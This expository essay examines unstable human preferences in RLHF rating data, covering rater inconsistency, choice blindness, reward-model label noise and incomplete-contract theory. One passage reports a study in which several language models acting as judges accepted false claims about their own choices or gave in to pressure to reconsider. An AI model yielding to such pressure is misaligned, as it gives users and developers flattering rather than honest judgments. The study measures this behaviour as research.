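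Keswani and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature. They counted a pair as difficult if those weights gave the two patients similar total scores. Answers were less stable for difficult pairs. They were also less stable when people took longer to decide, though that link was modest. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it is related to how people were deciding.

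But a stored preference with random error would also lead people to reverse difficult choices more often, because error more easily tips a close call, even if their values never change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which fixed values can't explain as easily, although the trend was weak. They then split people at the median by how stable their answers were and by how stable their models were.

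- The 196 people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on.
- The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models kept using many features in much the same way.
- The 153 people who were unstable in both respects kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature.

People in the first group may have been constructing a preference. Keswani and colleagues cite Hoeffler and Ariely's work on how people simplify their decisions with practice. If that happened here, the later choices express a better-formed view. But they may also have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient, and the choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Inviting people back after a few months would help, because a settled preference should remain after the tiredness has worn off.

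Some of the instability may come from forcing people to decide. Flanigan and Si distinguish between conflict, such as choosing between one's mother and a thousand strangers, and indifference, such as choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. When a choice is forced, both are recorded as preferences. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided could greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices about who should get a kidney with those of several language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People expressed indecision far more often than the models, which rarely did so even when they could choose to flip a coin.

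Unstable answers also make it harder to train an AI system on a person's moral choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both. For the unstable group, the predictions also tended to get worse as time passed after training. Developers could give more weight to recent answers. That would make sense if people were working out what they valued, but if they were only getting bored, it would give the most weight to their least careful choices.

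## Ratings of chatbot answers

Most people who rate AI outputs for training read what a chatbot has written and say how good it is, or which of two responses is better. Ghafouri and colleagues found people who gave the same response very different scores on different occasions, and they argue that many ratings don't express a preference at all. The scores varied even though rating a response should be easier than deciding who gets a kidney, since the whole response is on the screen and nobody's life depends on the answer.

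### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. In every example, one person scored the same response more than once.

| Kind of rating | What the rater does | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Gives a number without having a view | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it little weight |
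| Constructed preference | Forms a view from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude, which may not be firm yet | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

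To tell these apart, a developer can repeat or reword an item, as in the tests for Ana's rating. The developer can also reverse the order of the two responses, which can expose raters who take shortcuts, and compare a rater's answers to several items about the same value.

None of these checks will detect raters who understand the instructions differently but apply their own reading consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may score an answer the same way every time, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the task.

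### What counts as a contradiction

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms, the other dataset the researchers used, was designed to test consistency. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software that compares meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

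Both counts include pairs that a consistent person could have rated differently. In PRISM, the user's message was identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the chatbot's response was identical in only 65. Where the responses differed, the rater may have liked one better. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, 55 per cent of 43,933 pairs from PRISM were inconsistent.

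A bigger problem is that the PluriHarms figure counts some justified differences in ratings as inconsistent. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request to be worse than the other in four of those pairs. In one pair, for example, the worse request asks for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Going by the definitions in their appendix, raters scored the worse request more than 15 points higher in 27 per cent of the 392 comparisons on these four pairs, as careful raters should. These make up about 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as "inconsistent".

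The other three pairs, with 281 comparisons, are a fairer test because the two requests in each pair are supposed to be equivalent. In 17 per cent of these comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

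A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. The first reactor request asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity", which sounds like sabotage, while the second asks how to maximise power output, which sounds more like reckless management. Raters gave them average scores of 80 and 65. The gap could be a framing effect or a response to a real difference, but neither explanation makes scores of 100 and 0 easy to defend.

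Another pair of questions is about how to find weaknesses in an app. One version is on behalf of a security researcher and the other is for someone studying security testing. The average scores were almost the same, 48 and 49, yet 22 per cent of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. If one wording had sounded worse to most people, the averages would have differed more, so individual error seems a likelier explanation, unless the wording pushed different people in opposite directions.

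### Can anyone have a view about "Hello"?

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the message, the response and the AI model were all identical. They classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions don't describe ratings in general, because the 44 cases were chosen for having scores at least 15 points apart. The classification also depended partly on content, since the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each kind of exchange. They thought nobody could for greetings and thanks, and all 18 of these cases were classified as non-attitudes. This method made it hard for a greeting to be classified as anything else, yet the researchers take the strong link between content and type as evidence that their categories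 capture something real. They say that content did not dictate the result.

The person who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may well have had no view of it. They may instead have found it pleasant the first time and tiresome the third, or compared it with the other responses they had just seen, in which case the scores would be constructed preferences. The three scores are not enough to tell these possibilities apart, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

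Comparing scores for greetings with scores for insults would help show whether the ratings carry information. A person with no view of chatbot replies should, on average, score an insult as highly as a greeting. If a person always scores insults below 10, their scores for greetings carry some information, however unstable they are. Ghafouri and colleagues make a milder claim in the paper's listing at the machine learning conference ICML than in its abstract. In the listing, they say that their framework raises the question of whether developers are treating noise as a signal.

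### Removing the inconsistent raters

Unstable ratings can change the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five PluriHarms raters and labelled each request harmful or not by majority, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the label of 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so leaving out the others would make a chatbot trained on the labels more cautious.

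However, this filter assesses consistency without repeated or reworded items. It compares the spread of a person's scores for requests on one theme, such as privacy or harm to children, with the spread in a random selection of that person's scores. Suppose three requests about animals range from mildly unpleasant to horrific. Someone who scores them 90, 90 and 90 will tend to look more consistent than someone who scores them 20, 60 and 95, even if the second person would give the same scores next year. The filter may therefore remove people who draw distinctions within a theme, and these people would also tend to have lower averages, because they give low scores to the mild cases.

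Labels from small panels are also unstable, whichever raters are chosen. Keeping only the more consistent half of the raters changed the labels of 17 requests, and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11. The experiment is good evidence that harm labels depend on who the raters are, but weaker evidence that the excluded raters lacked preferences.

### Swapped choices

Researchers can also test a preference by telling people that they chose something they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice this choice blindness. In the original experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly swapped the faces. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

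Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with chatbot responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had released for RLHF. After some choices, participants saw a single response on a new page, under a heading saying they had selected it, and were asked why. On four of the 20 trials, it was the response they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went unnoticed or at least unmentioned.

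One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The participant then saw the other, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and praised this second explanation as specific and accurate.

A person can miss a swap and still have had a preference. The new page showed only one response and no label such as A or B, so people had to remember which text they had picked. Two paragraphs on the same subject are easy to confuse. Some people may also have noticed the swap but assumed the computer was right or decided it wasn't worth arguing. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

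The reasons people gave also suggest that many of them had a preference. In 69 of the 200 swapped trials, the justification matched the response the person had originally chosen, not the one on the screen. In 42 it matched the substituted response, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. These numbers are uncertain because language models classified most of the justifications. Still, someone who praises details of a response that is no longer on the screen evidently remembers something about why they liked it.

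Wu reasonably replies that choice blindness can change preferences as well as hide them. In earlier experiments, people who accepted a swapped face tended to choose that face later, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote. A preference that changes so easily was probably not firm. But real rating platforms record the original click and don't swap it, so 91 per cent is not an error rate for RLHF data. Showing people the same pairs again a week later would test more directly whether those clicks were stable, and Wu lists this as future work.

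### What wrong labels do to a reward model

If some recorded choices are close to random, they may damage the reward model. Wu trained a smaller and a larger reward model on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16.3 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. For the larger model, the gap halved at 32.6 per cent. The share of test pairs that the smaller model ordered correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

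The Bradley-Terry model explains why the gap shrinks so much faster than the accuracy. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer $x$ to $y$. The fitted gap between their values is

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.20$$

If a random fifth of the labels are reversed, the recorded share preferring $x$ falls to $0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1=0.74$, and the gap to

$$\ln\frac{0.74}{0.26}\approx 1.05$$

The model still puts $x$ first, but by less than half the margin. With enough data, random reversals can't change the order until they reach 50 per cent. A developer who checks only the order may therefore miss a large loss of information about how much better one response is than the other.

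This loss can affect what a chatbot produces. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used a reward model to select the highest-scoring response to each, and scored the selected responses with a model trained on unaltered labels. As the share of reversed labels rose, the selected responses got worse. At 50 per cent they were no better than random, as expected, since the labels are then pure noise. The corrupted model still gave higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so its own scores gave no sign of the problem.

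Reversing the labels on the closest 30 per cent of pairs did much more harm than reversing labels on clear pairs. This is worrying because people are presumably least sure of their preferences when two responses are close. But raters with no preference would choose at random and get about half of the labels right, whereas the experiment reversed every label in the close pairs.

It is also unclear how many real labels are wrong. The participants in the choice blindness experiment agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, and Wu suggests that the data could be approaching the point where the gap halves. But two people with firm and opposite tastes will disagree every time without either making a mistake. Both reward models were far smaller than those developers use, and larger ones may be more or less sensitive to wrong labels.

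### Scores against rankings

People's scores for responses can also be inconsistent with their direct comparisons of them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal et al., 2023), an early paper on this, ranked pairs of responses by their scores and checked whether the rankings matched direct comparisons of the same pairs. The two methods disagreed enough for the paper to treat the inconsistency as a problem in its own right.

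Some of the disagreement may not be preference reversal. The paper counts the two methods as consistent only if they give the same result, including ties. Someone who gives two responses 4 out of 5 but slightly prefers one in a direct comparison counts as inconsistent, even though a five-point scale is too coarse to show a slight preference. In a true reversal, the scores favour one response and the comparison favours the other. This can happen because people score each response on its own but compare two side by side, as buyers did with Hsee's dictionaries. A fluent reply with a factual error may look good until the rater sees a reply that gets the fact right.

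Developers have mostly settled on comparisons. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online book on RLHF, reports that they usually train on rankings and keep any scores as extra information. Raters often indicate how much better one response is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to which response won, losing information about how strongly the raters feel.

A comparison also doesn't show whether either response is good. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, in which case the rater is choosing the less bad one. Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, lets users declare a tie.

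Some developers still build comparisons out of scores. For example, they use UltraFeedback, a popular dataset scored by a language model, and pair the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Wu notes that a bug distorted some of the dataset's scores for months, and that correcting them changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Teaching people how to answer

Developers usually try to find a formula that describes how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people choose in the way a formula assumes.

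Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. They first learned the scoring rules. For example, the vehicle might lose 1 point for every move, gain 1 for every coin and gain 50 for reaching its destination. A person could judge a path by the points it earned, called the partial return, or by how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones, called regret.

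Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. One path takes it three moves farther away and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. The other takes it three moves closer and picks up no coins, for a total of −3. Partial return favours the first path. But after the first path the vehicle is eight moves away and can finish with at most 41 points, while after the second it is two moves away and can finish with at most 45. The first path has a regret of 4 and the second a regret of 0, so regret favours the second.

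The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

- They displayed the partial return or the regret of each path beside it. People moved towards whichever rule matched the number they saw.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice. This also worked for both rules. When people then judged paths in a different game, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because the harder calculation had tired them out.
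- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the others asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. The question about immediate outcomes had a small but significant effect, and the one about decision-making had no significant effect.

The last two experiments had only nine or ten people per group. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly encouraged a different one.

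Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions change how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the game because everyone had learned the same scoring rules, and the researchers could check whether a reward model recovered them. The model usually recovered the rules more reliably after the interventions, though in one experiment training people to use partial return made recovery less reliable. People can also answer a question about immediate outcomes differently from one about good decisions without contradicting themselves, because the two questions aren't equivalent.

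There are no scoring rules to check chatbot ratings against. If a developer trains people to judge responses by accuracy and their choices become more consistent, the training may have helped them express what they already cared about, or it may have replaced their standard with the developer's. Even in the game, people given no special instructions tended to judge by regret, so teaching them to use partial return moved them away from how they would naturally have judged. Training Ana to rate languages only by how well families can talk to one another would make her ratings steadier, but it would also fix in advance how much the children's enjoyment counts.

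Some influences on raters work through their beliefs about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A person who trusts the car's driving may prefer the short road, and one who doesn't will prefer the long one. In the paper's experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A stored preference for a quick, safe journey would also produce this pattern, so the sensible remedy here is to give raters accurate information about what the system can do.

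### Replies from defenders of current practice

The simplest defence of RLHF is that errors cancel out when many people rate many responses. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to present advertisements, supports this. It repeatedly split people's judgments into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones.

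However, averaging doesn't remove an effect that the method has on every rater. If a layout makes long responses look more thorough, both halves of the sample will favour long responses. Randomizing the order of the two responses, as *LLMAdBench* did, cancels the effect of order, and developers could randomize the wording too.

A more sophisticated defence is that statisticians can model the errors, for example by giving each rater a separate error rate or letting some items be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four kinds of rating need different treatments rather than one model with more parameters. But they accept that a person who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it.

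Better models also need the right data. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose response A. Perhaps every one of them leans slightly towards A and picks it 60 per cent of the time. Or perhaps 20 per cent firmly prefer A and the rest, like Converse's random group, toss a coin. If each person judges the pair once, no model can tell these apart from that pair alone. Asking everyone twice can. In the first case, people repeat their answer with probability

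$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

and in the second with probability

$$0.2+0.8\times 0.5=0.60$$

Most RLHF datasets don't include such repeats, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

Defenders can also say that raters judge clear differences in quality consistently, which seems true. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of responses again after three days. They were more likely to prefer the same response again if they had first called it "much better" rather than "slightly better". The slight preferences were so unstable that the paper tested its models only on the strong ones. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it leaves out the cases people find hard to decide, which are likely to include many questions about values and most unprecedented outcomes.

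People can also be consistent individually without agreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. But different raters agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, with a score of 0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. These were judgments of similarity rather than preferences, and one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale. Still, the results would make sense if raters had steady but different ideas of what "similar" means. Repeated items alone would not reveal those differences.

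### Repeated items and other remedies

Repeating items is the cheapest remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5 to 8 per cent of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings would spend another $250 on repeats.

For more important datasets, they suggest also writing equivalent versions of 10 to 15 per cent of the items, to find those where the wording affects the ratings. The most thorough option is to bring raters back after a week or two, give them both versions of some items on different days, and interview 10 to 20 of them. This would roughly double the cost. They also want raters to be able to answer "unsure", which would probably remove some non-attitudes, as "don't know" does in opinion surveys.

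It is less obvious what developers should do with the inconsistent answers they find. Leaving them out makes the data cleaner, but some come from people who see merit on both sides. A model trained only on confident raters may learn that a contested question has a clear answer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict filters can discard useful ratings, and say nobody yet knows whether filtering by their checks produces better reward models.

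Wu proposes asking raters how confident they are, checking for contradictions across several comparisons, and making them state their criteria before they choose. The last idea resembles the method Gregory and colleagues proposed for oil spills, and would give whoever designs the procedure similar influence over the answers.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and reject the aim of matching an AI system to the preferences people have now. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and that these change over time, partly through contact with AI. A developer should therefore limit how a system changes them. They propose five constraints:

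- The system should not set a person's wants, goals and values against one another.
- The person should be able to look back later and endorse what happened.
- The system should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The third constraint has a simple mathematical form. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's expected preferences at time $t$ when using the system, and $\theta_t^0$ their expected preferences under some baseline, such as not using it or learning from a human tutor. The total difference must stay within a budget $B$:

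$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(\theta_t,\theta_t^0)\le B$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two sets of preferences are. A second limit applies to the difference at each moment.

The constraints depend on one another. A system could satisfy the second by persuading people to approve of whatever it had done. The third is meant to prevent this, but it requires someone to measure $\theta_t$, which brings back all the problems of elicitation. Kanwal and Tran recognise that asking about a preference can change it, and their model includes the way a system presents questions. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how large the budget should be.

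For unprecedented outcomes, the baseline is especially hard to choose. Without AI, Ana would never have considered an AI-made language, so she has no earlier preference about it to protect. Her attitudes to family and learning could serve as a baseline, but they may not settle what she should think of the language. Kanwal and Tran also assume a fixed target, the person's "true experienced well-being", which the system has to estimate. They are therefore still searching for a stored value, but in well-being rather than in preferences.

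### How much training still depends on human ratings

These problems still matter because developers still use human ratings, although by 2026 they had alternatives for some tasks. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a poem follows the user's instructions, and AI models can compare responses in place of people. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because it is expensive and slow to collect. A fairly small contract with a data company might cost about $500,000 and deliver ratings over six weeks.

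Developers still use human preferences, particularly for qualities that no program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues consider them central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, so nobody outside the leading companies can say exactly how much human preferences matter. He adds that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

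AI judges have their own weaknesses. In a calm tone, Wu falsely told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. When Wu instead described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 per cent of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

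Developers who replace human raters with AI judges still need human ratings, because they usually test the judges by how well they agree with people. On items where the human ratings are mostly non-attitudes, this agreement isn't evidence that a judge has learned what people value.

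## Contracts and AI objectives stated in payoffs alone

Two firms that sign a contract about a product nobody has invented can't examine what they are valuing, unlike people who rate a chatbot's answer. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that the firms can still do as well as if they could describe the product, provided they can forecast how much it might be worth to them.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every situation the parties would like it to cover. Most real contracts are incomplete. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, gives the example of the US State Department, whose mandate is to promote the country's long-range security and well-being but doesn't list the situations that might arise. A firm that hires a laboratory to invent something is in a similar position, because the research is meant to find out what the invention will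 be.

Tirole points out that people can foresee an event without being able to describe it. The firm may know that a successful invention would be worth $10 million to it without having any idea how the invention would work. It could sign a contract under which the laboratory describes a technique after the research, and the firm either buys it for $9 million or rejects it and pays nothing. The firm will accept only a technique worth at least $9 million, so the laboratory can't earn anything by offering a useless one. The laboratory's reward for success is the same as if the contract had described the invention.

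### The irrelevance theorem

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, extend this idea to a wide range of contracts. The parties number the options that might exist and write down what each could be worth to each party. When the real options appear, the parties match each one to a number. For example, two firms might expect three designs, one worth $10 million to the buyer and the others nothing. They can agree now to trade the design worth $10 million and find out later which one it is.

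Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, states the result informally. If parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, it doesn't matter that they can't describe the physical events in advance, because some contract will leave them no worse off than if they could. A payoff here is the value of an outcome to a person, as distinct from a description of what happens. Economists sometimes call this the irrelevance theorem. Its main assumptions are:

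- The parties can forecast the probabilities of their payoffs, including how their own investments would change them, and they agree on these probabilities.
- Once the event has happened, each party knows what every option is worth to both of them. A court doesn't need to know this, but it can check whether an option is feasible.
- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate. If they can't, a version of the theorem still holds when they dislike risk.
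- The contract they want gives them the same payoffs in any two situations that differ only in features nobody cares about.

Maskin and Tirole illustrate the last assumption with a worker who makes a widget for a customer. The widget may turn out well or badly by luck, but it is blue if the worker tried hard and red if the worker didn't. If the parties could foresee the colours, the customer could pay for a blue widget and spare the worker the risk of bad luck. If they can't, a contract stated in payoffs won't help, because the colour doesn't affect either party's payoff. The customer then has to pay more for a better widget, so the worker bears the risk.

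Maskin and Tirole were criticising economists whose models assumed that people could calculate the expected payoff of every decision but couldn't write contracts about events they were unable to describe. They argue that people who could do those calculations could also get round the problem of description. They don't claim that real people can forecast their payoffs so well.

In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) give the example of a commuter who can choose a route without thinking of every building site and ambulance, given a good estimate of how long each route takes. The example is convincing because a journey takes a certain number of minutes whether or not anyone asks about it. The theorem treats payoffs as if they, too, were fixed whether or not anyone asks about them.

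### Maskin's model in numbers

Maskin's illustrative model has a seller who will produce a new good and a buyer who will use it. With some invented figures, in millions of dollars, it works like this:

1. The firms sign a contract. Neither can describe the good yet.
2. The seller spends 0.5 on research, which makes the good worth $v=10$ to the buyer. The buyer spends 0.5 on developing a component, which lowers the seller's production cost to $c=8$. No court can check these four figures, but both firms know the value and the cost by the time they trade.
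3. The seller announces a cost, $\hat c$, and the buyer announces a value, $\hat v$. Either could lie.
4. The seller may challenge the buyer's announcement. If the seller doesn't, the buyer may challenge the seller's.
5. If nobody makes a challenge, the seller delivers the good at the price

$$p=\hat v+\hat c+k$$

where $k$ is a constant that the firms chose at the start. With $k=-9$ and honest announcements, the price is $10+8-9=9$. After paying for their investments, the seller makes $9-8-0.5=0.5$ and the buyer makes $10-9-0.5=0.5$.

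The price rises with both the good's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller, so each firm receives the whole benefit of its own investment. If the seller's research makes the good worth 1 more to the buyer, the price rises by 1 and the seller gains 1. If the buyer's component cuts the seller's cost by 1, the price falls by 1 and the buyer gains 1. Each firm therefore invests the amount that is best for the two of them together.

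The buyer would like to understate the value, because announcing 6 instead of 10 would lower the price from 9 to 5. The seller's right to challenge the announcement is meant to prevent this. If the seller challenges, the buyer has to pay the seller a fine of 20, and the seller then offers the buyer the good for 8. A buyer who valued the good at 6 would refuse, but one who values it at 10 will accept, which proves that the announcement was false.

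If the buyer walks away, the challenge has failed and the seller pays a fine of 40. The seller would be 20 worse off overall, so it challenges only when the buyer has lied. The buyer expects this and tells the truth. The same procedure, with the roles reversed, keeps the seller honest about the cost.

The fine of 40 has to go to an outsider. If it went to the buyer, a buyer who had lied could walk away to collect it. But the two firms would rather split the 40 than give it away, so they have a reason to renegotiate just before the seller pays. Maskin solves this by replacing the fine with a gamble: the seller is equally likely to pay the buyer a large sum or receive the same sum from the buyer. The gamble is worth nothing on average, so a buyer who doesn't mind risk gains nothing by making a fair challenge fail, but a seller who dislikes risk will still avoid making a false challenge.

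Renegotiation is more harmful in Tirole's example, where neither side minds risk as long as the laboratory never ends up owing money. The firm can refuse a good technique at $9 million, pretending it is useless, and then bargain for it and pay only $5 million if the two sides split the gain equally. Tirole shows that no contract can then promise the laboratory more than half of what its invention is worth.

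### A buyer with two values

The analysis so far assumes that the buyer has one value for the good. Suppose instead that the buyer values it at 10 when comparing it with something else and at 6 when naming a price. The gamblers in Las Vegas were also inconsistent between choosing and pricing, though they tended to put high prices on the bets they rejected.

| | Comparing | Pricing |
|---|---|---|
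| Value to the buyer | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of supplying the good | 8 | 8 |
| Gain from trade | 2 | −2 |
| Efficient decision | Trade | Don't trade |

A contract that promises to carry out the efficient decision now contains two incompatible instructions. The investments have the same problem. If spending another 1 on research would raise the value from 10 to 12 when measured by comparisons, but only from 6 to 6.5 when measured by prices, the extra spending is worthwhile only by the first measure.

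Maskin's procedure makes things worse because it uses both pricing and choice, and fines the buyer whenever the two disagree. Announcing a value is a kind of pricing, so the buyer sincerely says 6. The seller challenges this and offers the good for 8. Now comparing two options, the buyer takes the good and pays a fine of 20 for lying. A seller who knew about the inconsistency could do this every time. This resembles the money pump, except that the buyer has agreed to it in a contract.

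The buyer could avoid the fine by announcing 10, but would then pay 9 for a good they would price at 6. The parties could also redesign the challenge so that it ends with a question about price. The buyer would then pass by announcing 6 and appear to be lying by announcing 10. Whoever drafts the challenge would therefore decide which value counts, and so whether the firm should make the good.

As with the gambles, the parties would need an independent reason to trust choices over prices. Without one, a defender of stored preferences could not justify saying that the buyer really values the good at 10 and is just bad at pricing.

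Maskin accepts that people may not be able to foresee their payoffs as well as the argument requires. Better foresight wouldn't help this buyer, who could predict both answers perfectly and still have no single payoff to put in the contract. The parties could agree in advance that only choices count, as people agree on how to measure a plot of land before selling it. That would prevent disputes, but it would not make the trade more efficient than an agreement to use prices would.

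### Planning for what nobody has thought of

Other theorists have tried to model people who know that they can't foresee everything. Dekel and colleagues explain that an unforeseen contingency is a possibility someone isn't thinking about, not an event they give a probability of zero. Just hearing that it might or might not happen can therefore change the person's decision. A basketball fan may not know how Vancouver did against Sacramento last season, but is aware of not knowing, whereas the fan has probably never wondered whether the league will put a team in Toulouse.

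The economist David Kreps looked for signs of this awareness in people's behaviour. Someone who expects surprises will want to keep options open, even without being able to say what the surprises might be. Kreps therefore studied how people rank menus, meaning sets of options from which they will choose later. If their rankings satisfy certain conditions, they behave as if they were using the formula

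$$V(M)=\sum_{\theta}\max_{b\in M}U(b,\theta)$$

where $M$ is the menu, $b$ is an option on it, $\theta$ is one of the tastes the person might turn out to have, and $U(b,\theta)$ is the value of the option to someone with that taste.

Suppose Ana sits on her town's school board, which has to decide whether to teach an AI-made language or ban it. She might develop a taste under which teaching it is worth 3 and banning it 0, or one under which teaching it is worth 0 and banning it 2. Committing to teach it is worth $3+0=3$ and committing to ban it is worth $0+2=2$, but leaving the decision open is worth $3+2=5$. She can work this out without knowing what would give her either taste.

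For this, Ana needs a settled ranking of the menus, though not a settled view of the language. Kreps also assumes that she will know which option is best when the time comes, and that her answer won't depend on how the board puts the question.

The possible tastes in the formula may not correspond to anything in the person's mind. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who always prefers a longer menu, whatever is on it. A list of three possible tastes explains this preference perfectly, but so does a completely different list. In a separate paper, the same three economists solved this problem by including menus of lotteries. If each taste values a lottery at its average, only one list then fits the person's ranking of the menus. But that list is only as reliable as the ranking. If Ana ranked the menus differently on another questionnaire, the method would produce a different list,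 which would also be the only one that fit.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, assign a value to the unknown. They add "none of the above" to the known outcomes and infer from people's choices how good or bad those people expect it to be. A high value indicates excitement about the unknown, and a low value indicates fear. In their example, a patient chooses between an old medication and a new one that works better in tests but could have side effects nobody has imagined.

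Suppose success is worth 10 to the patient and failure 0. The old drug works 70 per cent of the time and holds no surprises, so it is worth 7. The new one works 80 per cent of the time, fails 10 per cent of the time and has a 10 per cent chance of doing something nobody has thought of. If $u$ is the value of the unknown, the new drug is worth

$$0.8\times 10+0.1\times 0+0.1u=8+0.1u$$

The patient should take it if $u$ is greater than −10. The value of $u$ represents the patient's attitude to surprises in general, not a forecast of how the patient would feel about a particular side effect, such as being able to smell rain a day early.

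Karni and Vierø assume that people's preferences among the outcomes they already know stay the same when they discover a new one. They note that Maskin and Tirole also rely on this assumption without stating it, and that the evidence is mixed. One experiment found no sign that such discoveries change people's attitudes to risk, while another found that experience of a poorly understood environment did change them. The jury studies give another reason to doubt the assumption, since people who had read about a fraud wanted to award more for an injury.

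A single value for everything unknown is also rather crude. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) points out that someone may expect good surprises from AI in radiology and bad ones from AI in warfare, and proposes a model with several kinds of unknown. This makes contracts difficult, because others can check whether something new has happened but not whether a person finds it wonderful or terrible. Maskin and Tirole avoid the difficulty by assuming that each party knows the other's payoffs after the event. Vierø treats these feelings as private, and adds that people's expectations about them may be wrong.

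Dekel and colleagues also doubted the assumption that people facing unforeseen events can anticipate their payoffs correctly, but they thought that dropping it was unlikely to have interesting consequences. That may be right if people merely misjudge a payoff that exists. But if there is no single payoff, as with the buyer who says both 10 and 6, it is unclear what an efficient contract would be.

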